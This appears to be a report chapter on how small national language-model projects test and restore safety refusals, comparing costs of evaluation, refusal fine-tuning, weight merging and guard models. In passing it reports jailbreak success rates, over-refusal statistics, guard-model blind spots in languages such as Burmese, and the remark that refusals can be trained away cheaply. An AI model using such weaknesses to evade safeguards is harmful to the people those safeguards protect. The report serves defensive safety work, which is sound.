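These developers describe their computing and data in more detail than their staff, so it is hard to tell how many people could have worked on safety. Money need not be the obstacle, because testing can cost far less than training. AI Sweden's continued pretraining took 92 × 30 × 24 = 66,240 processor-hours, or about $132,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Paying two people to read 2,500 answers each would cost about $2,500 at an assumed $30 an hour, or 2 percent as much. But free cloud credits cover only computing, so a company like Lelapa can have enough of it to train a model and still lack the money to hire native speakers to test it.

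A team may have done safety work even where a table like this has an empty cell. HiTZ's card for its Basque model Latxa gives no refusal results, but researchers at the same centre tested smaller Basque models for unsafe answers. Adan and colleagues likewise use "not documented" in their findings to mean unreported, not absent. Whether a test was never run or just not reported, a school choosing a chatbot can't rely on it, so the school should ask the developers for results or run a test itself.

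### Test requests are harder to get than safe answers

Cendol, an early Indonesian model, shows how little safety material a national project may have. Its developers used 187 safety examples, according to Azmi and colleagues, and did not release them, so the next Indonesian team could not build on them. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center had nearly a hundred times as many harmful requests for its Spanish model. To test Cendol, its developers relied on translated English tests such as TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness, and the hate-speech test ToxiGen, neither of which checks whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

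A small team can't easily use commercial models to write more harmful requests. Azmi and colleagues wrote 15 to 25 by hand for each category of harm, and GPT-4o's filters kept them from using it to add more.

Yet GPT-4o did write safe answers to 2,014 of the finished requests, and it put 500 of them into colloquial Indonesian. Its refusals seem to have been triggered more by inventing harmful requests than by working with existing ones. A small team can therefore get safe answers cheaply, but it will probably have to think of the local harms itself. That may be better anyway, since a foreign model is unlikely to identify which rumours have caused violence in a particular province.

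### A budget in hours

The time needed to judge answers by hand is

hours = N × k × r × t / 60

where N is the number of requests, k the number of times the model answers each one, r the number of readers and t the minutes per answer. The Indonesian test has 500 requests in five language varieties, or 2,500 in all. With one answer each, two readers and one minute per answer, the total is 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours.

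One minute per answer is a rough average. Sailor2's answers in formal Indonesian averaged 2,154 characters, so someone reading 1,000 characters a minute would need more than two minutes for each. Two people would then spend about 180 hours on Sailor2 alone.

Preparing a test of this size takes much longer than judging it once. The quantities below come from the Indonesian study, but the minutes are guesses:

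| Task | Requests | Minutes each | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write local requests by hand | 321 | 20 | 107 |
| Check machine-written local requests | 721 | 3 | 36 |
| Correct requests translated from English | 1,472 | 3 | 74 |
| Correct versions in four other language varieties | 2,000 | 4 | 133 |
| Total | | | 350 |

The real total would be higher, because this estimate leaves out jailbreaks, the work of agreeing on what counts as harm, and the time spent reading machine-written requests that the team then throws away.

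Suppose the team releases four versions in its first year and judges each one once, along with the starting model for comparison. Those five rounds take 417 hours, on top of the 350. The total of 767 hours is nearly half of a 1,600-hour working year. This is manageable for a national programme but a lot for a university group of four or five people who also have to train the model.

The team should try each request several times if users can choose a temperature above zero, but reading the answers from five tries per request would take two readers 417 hours per release. A judge model can do most of this reading, but people still have to measure its errors separately in each language. Two readers need 50 hours to label 300 answers in each of the five varieties, whether the judge scores 2,500 answers or 50,000. With one try per request, the judge model saves only 33 hours. It becomes worthwhile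 when the team wants many tries or compares many checkpoints.

Computing is a very small part of this budget. If answers average 500 tokens and one processor generates a total of 1,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous requests, it finishes all 2,500 answers in about 21 minutes.

A team that uses a commercial judge model also risks the provider withdrawing or changing the judge. The scores for this year's release then could not be compared with last year's. If the team has saved every answer, it can score the old ones again with the new judge.

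### Borrowed tests and filters

Some test material already exists. Japan's AI Safety Institute has open-sourced a testing tool and dataset, according to AISI Japan's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. The Korean telecoms company KT and its partners published XL-SafetyBench, a set of 5,500 test items about the languages and cultures of ten countries, including South Korea, Germany, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Seventeen experts from companies, public bodies and universities took part, according to 서 (2026) in *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*. The set averages 550 items per country, slightly more than the 500 requests in the Indonesian parallel test. A team from one of the ten countries could save weeks by starting with XL-SafetyBench, but a team from Laos or Malawi may find little it can use.

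Guard models are also available for some languages. The Korean internet company Kakao (2025) released three, optimised for Korean language and culture, under a licence that allows commercial use. A Korean school could use them to screen messages in whatever chatbot it runs.

A team with some money can hire a testing firm such as AIDX, a private company in Singapore. AIDX has a database of about 10,000 test cases covering risks including threatening content, cultural bias and privacy. Its founder warns that a safe model does not guarantee a safe service, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*. If a small team paid only for a test of the model, the finished chatbot, with its own instructions and filters, would go unchecked.

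University researchers have probably been the most useful outside testers so far. They produced most of the comparisons between national models and related models, including those for SahabatAI, the Nordic Llama and KazLLM. They didn't need permission because the weights were public. But their tests came too late to affect the versions they examined, and nobody had to repeat them for the next version.

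### Who controls an outside test

Adan and colleagues looked for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, read 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers separately coded each project from public documents and then settled their disagreements.

Researchers asked who led the design of each project, choosing the harms, tasks and scoring, and who controlled its infrastructure, meaning the computing, data, funding and access to models. In four projects, African participants at most shared in the design, and outsiders controlled the infrastructure. In five, Africans led the design but depended on infrastructure that others controlled, or ran no models at all. In only three, Africans led the design and controlled at least part of the infrastructure. Lelapa is one of these three, although Microsoft could have withdrawn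 its credits.

The ten-language test by government institutes belongs to the first group. Kenya's institute annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers, but it did not choose the models or the measures. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the annotation guide and built the scoring tool. The published records do not show that Kenya has a right to repeat the test.

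Kenya had a larger part in the next joint exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). It contributed ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore again ran the tests and supplied the scoring guides. Automated scores differed from human ones on 15 to 41 percent of results, depending on the scoring model, and in most categories the automated scorers performed worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan reviewers were therefore well placed to notice the scorer's mistakes in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scorer.

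A shortage of money doesn't fully explain this division of work. Canada translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi answers, but it has no documented model runs in either exercise. Either country may have agreed to specialise in language work, but public documents don't show whether it did.

Adan and colleagues conclude that design authority alone never gave African evaluators more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also looked at only twelve projects, most of which have little to do with refusals. One studied speech recognition, another studied the sentiment of tweets, and a third adapted a fetal ultrasound model. Only the two joint government exercises come close to testing whether a model helps people do harm.

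The problem should be easier to solve for open national models than for the closed commercial models that several of these projects tested. Both models in the ten-language test have public weights, so Kenya could in principle rerun the Kiswahili part on rented processors with Singapore's prompts, guide and scoring tool.

Two of the African projects had modest resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed about 20 processor-hours for its speech study. A South African team without dedicated funding labelled tweets in five languages using university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers, though relying on volunteers limited how much it could do. A national project can greatly help outside testers by publishing its test requests, annotation guide and raw answers along with the weights, but it should hold some requests back so that later models aren't trained on them.

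### State testing in South Korea

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of a state research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT. On 29 December 2025 the ministry published the results of its first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. Kanana scored higher on various safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both were more than a year old by then, so the comparison was not very demanding.

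The institute had tested 42 Korean and foreign models by April 2026, but for most of them it published only the names and the kinds of test. The main exception was the Kanana evaluation, which it ran with a Korean standards body. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that people in the industry suspect the institute feared exposing the gap between foreign models and those in the government's model competition. The same ministry oversees the institute and runs the competition, so poor results would also embarrass the ministry. In June 2026 the institute's director promised to publish as much as possible unless the company refuses, and said that some models might stay anonymous.

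The ministry replies that other countries publish even less. According to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*, the ministry counts two joint evaluations by the United Kingdom and the United States, and none by Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France or Australia. The article also reports that none of the 42 evaluations took place before the model's release, and that Korea has no legal channel for obtaining a model in advance.

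The director confirmed in November 2026 that companies do not simply invite the institute to test their models. The institute supplies evidence, and the company or the government decides whether to release a model. It has taken part in checks of AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly put them to use, as 김 (2026) reports in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. The director also doubts that one institute can test for everything, since judging whether a model helps with dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it.

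Companies do some safety testing themselves. Kakao released two small Kanana-2 models on 28 July 2026 and announced on 18 August that they had beaten similar Google and Alibaba models on its own safety platform. Kakao plans to test future models before release, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. Publishing these results is better than publishing nothing, but Kakao chose the platform, the measures and the competitors.

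The Korean institute hopes to open a public portal in early 2027 for reports after launch, which will give people information or pass their case to the responsible agency. The institute and the ministry have also recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and risks, which the institute verifies and shares with the companies concerned. A small national project could run a smaller version with a web form and one person to read the reports. The director stresses that investigators need logs to find out what went wrong. The developer of an open model has no logs from copies that other people run, so it depends on users to send the exact request and answer.

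### Two points out of a hundred

The Korean government also tests safety in its competition to build a national model. In the first round, in January 2026, a state agency's test of mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety counted for 10 of 100 points, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. In the second round, in August, the agency's test counted for 15 points and covered seven fields, which 서 (2026) lists in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* as mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If each test weighted its fields equally, safety was worth 2 points in the first round and about 2.1 in the second.

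So few points could hardly decide the outcome. In the second round, the best team scored 13.4 on the agency's whole test, 0.35 points above the average. On an international capability index worth 25 points, the best score was 2.4 points above the average. The ministry published the top score for each test but no total scores or overall ranking (Money Today, 2026). A Korean school also can't tell from a single score for seven fields which team's model refuses most reliably.

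The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud in the first round for lack of originality, because its model used parts with weights that Naver had not trained from scratch. The published accounts of the scoring mention no similar minimum standard for safety. The institute's director says the institute evaluated the safety of the competition's models, but it is unclear whether its findings affected who advanced.

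This lack of emphasis on safety is more of a concern because the originality rule requires teams to train from newly initialised weights, so their models inherit no refusals. The third round is due to produce two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). A pass mark for refusals in Korean, with published results, would give the teams a stronger reason than two points do to teach their models to refuse.

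### Legal duties of teams that adapt a model

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer who modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. AI Sweden trained Llama 3 on another 227 billion tokens, roughly 1.5 percent of the about 15 trillion Meta had used, so it is far below that threshold. A developer above the threshold has duties only for its own changes, and for all but the most powerful models these mainly concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it and label its output. The act also requires companies to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, but only if its training used at least 10^26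 operations, more than twice what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The EU and South Korean laws both add duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and healthcare, but their general rules would not require a small team to test its model's refusals in its own language.

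## Can missing refusals be restored at a cost a small team can bear?

A small team can cheaply restore most refusals of plainly stated harmful requests. In the Indonesian test by Azmi and colleagues, Sailor2 gave more unsafe answers than any other model. After the researchers briefly trained it on safe answers to harmful requests, its unsafe answers in formal Indonesian fell from 201 to 35 out of 500. It is harder to restore refusals without making the model refuse harmless requests too, and the experiment did not test whether Sailor2 did so.

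### About 1,600 examples in formal Indonesian

Azmi and colleagues had 2,014 harmful requests in formal Indonesian, each with a safe answer from GPT-4o. They had told GPT-4o to reject prejudice firmly and to explain itself when it declined a request. They set aside a fifth of these pairs for validation, so Sailor2 learned from about 1,600. It saw each one only once, and the LoRA training added very few weights. These are its unsafe answers to 500 requests in each language variety:

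| Language | Before | After | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal Indonesian | 201 | 35 | 83% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 | 29 | 82% |
| Javanese | 196 | 45 | 77% |
| Sundanese | 178 | 45 | 75% |

Sailor2 improved almost as much in Javanese and Sundanese, although the training data contained neither language. A team may therefore not need refusal examples in every regional language, at least when the languages are related and the model can already write in them.

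The training worked best on requests that a model should refuse outright. On the 211 formal Indonesian requests about malicious uses and information hazards, unsafe answers fell from 75 to 1. On the 54 requests about misinformation, they fell only from 33 to 15. This makes sense because examples of refusals can teach a model when to decline but not which medical claims are true.

Sailor2 lost almost no ability. Its scores on six Indonesian tests of knowledge, culture and reasoning changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points.

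The safety result would probably be worse on new requests. The training and test requests came from the same collection, and a language model had written many of the local ones by imitating the same few handwritten examples. GPT-4o also wrote the training answers and judged the test answers, so some of Sailor2's gain may have come from sounding more like GPT-4o. Every training request was harmful, which could have taught the model to refuse too much. The six ability tests would not have revealed this, because they measure accuracy on benchmark questions rather than whether the model helps with harmless requests that sound risky.

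The training required very little computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If an example averages 500 tokens, one pass over 1,600 examples with an eight-billion-weight model takes about 4 × 10^16 operations. A processor that sustains 2 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in just over three minutes.

### Templates for 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues used their fill-in-the-blank method to make training data as well as tests. They began with 2,500 harmful English requests from a public collection, WildGuardMix, and set aside 500 for testing. In each language, Gemma wrote two paraphrases of each translated template and filled in each of the three versions up to five times, producing up to 15 harmful variants per request.

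To supply local references, Gemma wrote a "cultural card" for each language, listing groups, events and institutions. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the results. This process expanded 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages.

The training mix contained about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 answers to harmless requests and 1.85 million general instruction examples. The harmless requests included 25,000 short ones, such as one-sentence requests to write or explain something. Without these, almost every short request in the safety data would have had a refusal as its answer, and a model could have learned to refuse short requests.

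A second stage used preference pairs made from the fine-tuned model's own answers. For Apertus, 91 percent of the 58,272 pairs favoured a helpful answer to a harmless request over a refusal. The fine-tuned model seldom complied with harmful requests, so few pairs covered them. This stage therefore mostly corrected over-refusal.

The table gives results, in percent, for three instruct models before training, after fine-tuning, and after the preference stage. The first two columns are averages over 60 languages, and the third is the score on a school maths test.

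| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

Apertus refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than before. Llama became much safer and refused only slightly more harmless requests. Olmo still refused about seven times as many harmless requests as it had at the start. Its over-refusal rate rose from 0.3 to 45.1 percent in Swahili and from 0.4 to 43.6 percent in Estonian. Some of those requests may have deserved a refusal, but a school in Tallinn would still get a much less helpful chatbot.

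All three models also got worse at maths. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instruction data may have caused this, and that the fine-tuning was aggressive. Sailor2's much lighter training barely lowered its scores on six tests, but none of them covered maths. A national project could try replacing the general data with its own instruction data, but it would need to retest both safety and ability.

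The same recipe also worked on the pretrained base of Apertus-8B, which had not had much safety training. The resulting model gave unsafe answers 1.5 percent of the time and refused 7.7 percent of harmless requests, close to the results when the recipe started from the instruct version. Projects that build on a pretrained base can apparently teach refusals with the same data that others use to repair them.

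### Languages missing from the training data

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were absent from the training data. In these, the unsafe-answer rate fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent for Apertus and from 16.0 to 2.1 percent for Llama, nearly as low as in the training languages. Llama's rate in Basque, one of the sixteen, fell from 29.2 to 1.5 percent.

Results in some languages were worse than the averages, so a team still has to test its own language. Apertus improved only from 12.4 to 9.7 percent in Zulu and from 11.1 to 6.9 percent in Hausa. Olmo got worse in Amharic, from 5.8 to 23.1 percent, even though Amharic was in the training data. Perhaps Olmo had looked safe because it could barely write Amharic, and the training taught it enough Amharic to give harmful answers.

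Training on English refusals alone is less reliable. RefusEU, a 2026 project by Krasnodębska and colleagues, found that refusal training in English transfers unevenly to other languages. For instance, the large Llama model trained on English refusals still answered many harmful requests in Slovenian.

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a public Llama 3.1 8B model trained with RefusEU on the 315 requests that Deng and colleagues had translated into nine languages. Its unsafe-answer rate rounded to zero outside English, compared with 3.3 percent for Meta's original and 0.9 percent for the version trained on templates. All 315 requests are harmful, however, so a model that refused everything would score the same.

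The template-trained models also resisted jailbreaks. On harmful requests placed inside ten ready-made jailbreaks, the training cut unsafe answers from 31.8 to 0.2 percent for Apertus and from 24.6 to 0.5 percent for Llama. The training data also included jailbreaks, so a new kind might work more often.

Neuwinger and colleagues trained on 128 processors at once, but their fine-tuning of Apertus was short. It took 3,543 steps of 128 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or about 1.9 billion tokens. Under the same assumptions as for Sailor2, that is roughly 125 hours on one processor, or $250 at $2 an hour. The real cost could easily be twice that, and the preference stage adds more. The expensive part was making and checking the data, which they have published under a permissive licence.

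### Native speakers in ten African languages

People can check a larger share of a smaller dataset. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a safety dataset for Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. xAI's Grok 3 wrote English scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages. For each scenario, it wrote two harmless requests, two harmful ones and suitable answers. The team chose Grok partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects.

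Google Translate produced the African-language versions. Three native speakers per language rated the scenarios and labelled the requests, and annotators also reviewed the translations. Each language has 948 to 980 training requests and about 1,000 test requests. The test requests come from scenarios that do not appear in the training data, so this test is stricter than the one for Sailor2.

Fine-tuning on these requests and answers also made a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, better at sorting African-language requests into safe and unsafe, raising its score from 75.5 to 86.8 out of 100. A second small model, adapted from Qwen for African languages, improved mainly on the English versions. As rated by a judge model, both also gave fewer garbled or useless answers and more proper refusals.

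A more elaborate version of the training had the models classify each request before answering. This improved Tiny Aya Earth's answers but made the Qwen-based model's worse, so a small team may as well start with plain pairs of requests and answers.

Refusal training alone will not help much if the model barely writes the language. Azime and colleagues had a judge model score answers for language quality from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 in English but 8.4 in the African languages. Its score for handling risk also fell, from 76.0 to 32.2. A Wolof project starting from this model would have to teach it Wolof first, then retest its refusals once it could write useful answers.

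### Adding back the original maker's training

A team can sometimes recover refusals without any new examples. Suppose it has continued pretraining a base model for which the original maker also published an instruct version. The difference between those two models contains everything the maker's later training changed, including any refusals. The team can add this difference to its own model, a method known as weight merging:

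θ_new = θ_local + λ × (θ_instruct − θ_base)

Each θ is the full list of a model's weights, and λ sets how much of the difference to add. In this invented example, the models have only two weights:

| | Base | Instruct | Local | Merged, λ = 1 | Merged, λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Weight B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Local-language training did not change weight A, so merging with λ = 1 gives it the same value as in the instruct model. The two kinds of training pushed weight B in opposite directions, so merging with λ = 1 undoes part of what the model learned about the local language. Merging with λ = 0.5 undoes less of that learning but also restores less of the maker's training.

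A project that started from the instruct model should not use this formula, because its model already contains the difference. It can instead move its weights part of the way back:

θ_new = (1 − α) × θ_local + α × θ_instruct

With α = 0.3, the new model keeps 70 percent of every change the local training made, whether the change improved its Thai or damaged its refusals.

Merging can only restore refusals that the original developer trained into its model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave unsafe answers to a third of harmful requests in Slovenian, so merging it into a Slovenian model might well reproduce that gap. The two models must also have the same structure. If the team added Slovenian words to its model's vocabulary, some of that model's weights have no counterpart in Meta's.

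The evidence from language-adapted models is thin. Zamir and colleagues did not test refusals in their merged Chichewa and Māori models. The merged Thai model Typhoon did about as well as Meta's instruct model on plain requests and worse under jailbreaks. Measuring how much the merge restored would require testing the Thai model from before the merge.

Merging nevertheless takes little enough computing to try first. Three models with eight billion weights each take up about 48 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an ordinary server can do the addition in minutes. Testing takes longer, because trying five values of λ on 500 requests produces 2,500 answers, which would take two people about 83 hours to read. A judge model could first narrow the choice to one or two values.

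### How much a guard model catches

Adding a guard model leaves the national model's weights unchanged. SEA-SafeguardBench, by Tasawong and colleagues, tests how well guard models recognise harm in Southeast Asian languages. For one part, Google's software translated 600 requests from English safety tests into seven languages, and native speakers edited the translations. For the other parts, native speakers wrote requests about local subjects, or labelled and translated requests for content that breaks local taboos.

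The main score in the benchmark, the area under the precision-recall curve, is not the share of harmful requests that a guard catches. That share can be worked out from two other published figures, the false-alarm rate and F1, a score that combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If H is the number of harmful requests and A the number of false alarms, then

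harmful requests caught = F1 × (H + A) / (2 − F1)

The published rates fit a set with 349 harmful and 251 harmless requests. The table gives the results for two guards, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, both with eight billion weights, in percent:

| Language | Llama Guard: harmful requests caught | Llama Guard: false alarms | Qwen3Guard: harmful requests caught | Qwen3Guard: false alarms |
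| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 79 | 12.0 | 89 | 20.7 |
| Vietnamese | 74 | 12.4 | 89 | 25.5 |
| Indonesian | 73 | 11.6 | 88 | 28.3 |
| Thai | 71 | 11.6 | 86 | 23.9 |
| Tagalog | 71 | 15.1 | 84 | 29.1 |
| Malay | 70 | 12.7 | 87 | 29.1 |
| Tamil | 69 | 11.2 | 80 | 23.5 |
| Burmese | 57 | 10.8 | 76 | 21.5 |

Llama Guard misses twice as many harmful requests in Burmese as in English. Qwen3Guard catches more harmful requests in every language but raises about twice as many false alarms. When used as a guard, the general-purpose 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION model catches 97 percent of harmful Burmese requests by the same calculation, but flags 70 percent of harmless ones.

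A team can adjust the trade-off by changing the score at which the guard blocks a request. Guards usually block at 0.5, but Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma did best at around 0.1. The best setting may differ between languages, so the team needs some labelled local requests to find it.

Guards are much worse at detecting requests for content that breaks local taboos, such as a blog post in favour of bringing non-halal food into mostly Muslim communities. Their average detection score on these requests was about 36 points lower than on requests written by native speakers about other local subjects. People also disagree about these cases. Some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not, so the benchmark has a separate "sensitive" label for requests without a clear majority.

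### Training a guard for the region

The same group then built its own guards, described in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026). It trained versions with 4, 8 and 12 billion weights on 870,000 synthetic examples per language. A SEA-LION model wrote the requests from detailed instructions about a country, a topic and an imagined user. A model judged each example ten times, and the average determined whether it was labelled safe, sensitive or harmful.

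On taboo requests in Southeast Asian languages, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 61.7 out of 100, compared with 59.4 for a ShieldGemma model more than twice its size and 47.6 for Qwen3Guard. On general requests, SEA-Guard scored 93.6 and Qwen3Guard 91.0. On general answers, where local knowledge matters less, Qwen3Guard was ahead by 0.3 points. The same group designed both SEA-Guard and the benchmark, which may have helped SEA-Guard on the taboo requests.

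Even a well-funded synthetic dataset needs native speakers to check it. Tasawong and colleagues paid 32 native speakers $18 an hour to check 100 examples each. The speakers rated 8 percent of the examples as poor in both writing and labelling. Most of these were in Burmese, where the text sometimes mixed in Thai and English. At a minute per example, the whole check would have cost about $960.

A smaller guard may be enough for some projects. Average performance did not improve steadily as the number of examples per language rose from 200,000 to 600,000, although the smaller sets covered rare and culturally specific cases poorly. Azime and colleagues trained a guard with 270 million weights that could compete with the nine-billion-weight ShieldGemma in ten African languages. A model that small can run on an ordinary laptop.

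### What gets through and what gets blocked

Suppose a national model gives unsafe answers to 40 percent of harmful requests, and a guard catches 80 percent of harmful requests. If the two fail independently, the share that still gets an unsafe answer is

0.40 × (1 − 0.80) = 8 percent

The guard and the model may fail on the same requests. If the guard misses 20 out of 100 harmful requests and the model answers 40 unsafely, users get about 8 unsafe answers when the failures are independent, but 20 when all the requests the guard misses are among those 40. This could happen with slang or local references that neither recognizes as harmful. In Burmese, Llama Guard catches only 57 percent of harmful requests, so at the same 40 percent rate, about 17 percent would get unsafe answers even if the failures were independent.

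Checking the answer as well as the request gives two opportunities to detect harm, but the guard often misses it both times. When the request and the answer were both harmful, Llama Guard passed both in 25 percent of cases, according to Tasawong and colleagues. It misclassified more than 99 percent of cases where a harmless request had a harmful answer. A guard like this offers little protection to someone who asks an innocent question about medicine and gets dangerous advice.

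Even a guard with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a school chatbot gets 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The same guard would catch 80 of those, reducing unsafe answers from 40 to 8. At a false-alarm rate of 12 percent, it would also block 1,188 harmless requests, or 37 for every unsafe answer it prevents. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because many harmless requests in safety tests are written to resemble harmful ones. But even at 1 percent, the guard would block 99 harmless requests a day, more than the 80 harmful ones it catches.

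### Which repair to try first

None of these repairs can stop someone who downloads an open model to misuse it, because that person can remove the guard or train the refusals away. About 1,600 examples were enough to change Sailor2's behaviour, and removing refusals probably takes no more. The repairs protect people who use the model as released or through a service that runs a guard, as most pupils and office workers do.

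The methods differ mainly in how much work they need from native speakers. The hours below are rough estimates:

| Method | Data | Computing | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local refusal examples | About 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, plus harmless ones | Minutes on one processor | About 220 hours to write and correct 2,500 requests |
| Published templates | Free in 44 languages | About 125 processor-hours, plus the preference stage | An engineer who can run larger training jobs, and native speakers to check a sample |
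| Weight merging | None | Minutes on an ordinary server | One engineer |
| Existing guard model | A few hundred labelled requests to set the threshold | A second model running for every request | One engineer and a few days of native speakers' time |
| New guard model | 870,000 synthetic examples per language for SEA-Guard | Fine-tuning a model with 4 to 12 billion weights | 32 native speakers for seven languages |

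Merging and adding an existing guard are sensible first steps because a team can try both within days. If merging leaves too many unsafe answers, the next step would be light fine-tuning on local examples, with at least as many harmless requests as harmful ones. The published templates can supply both kinds in 44 languages, which would leave native speakers more time to write requests about local harms. Few small teams have reason to train their own guard, but neighbouring countries that share languages could split the cost of training one.

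Whatever method a small team uses, it has to test the repaired model again, and that testing will usually cost more than the repair.
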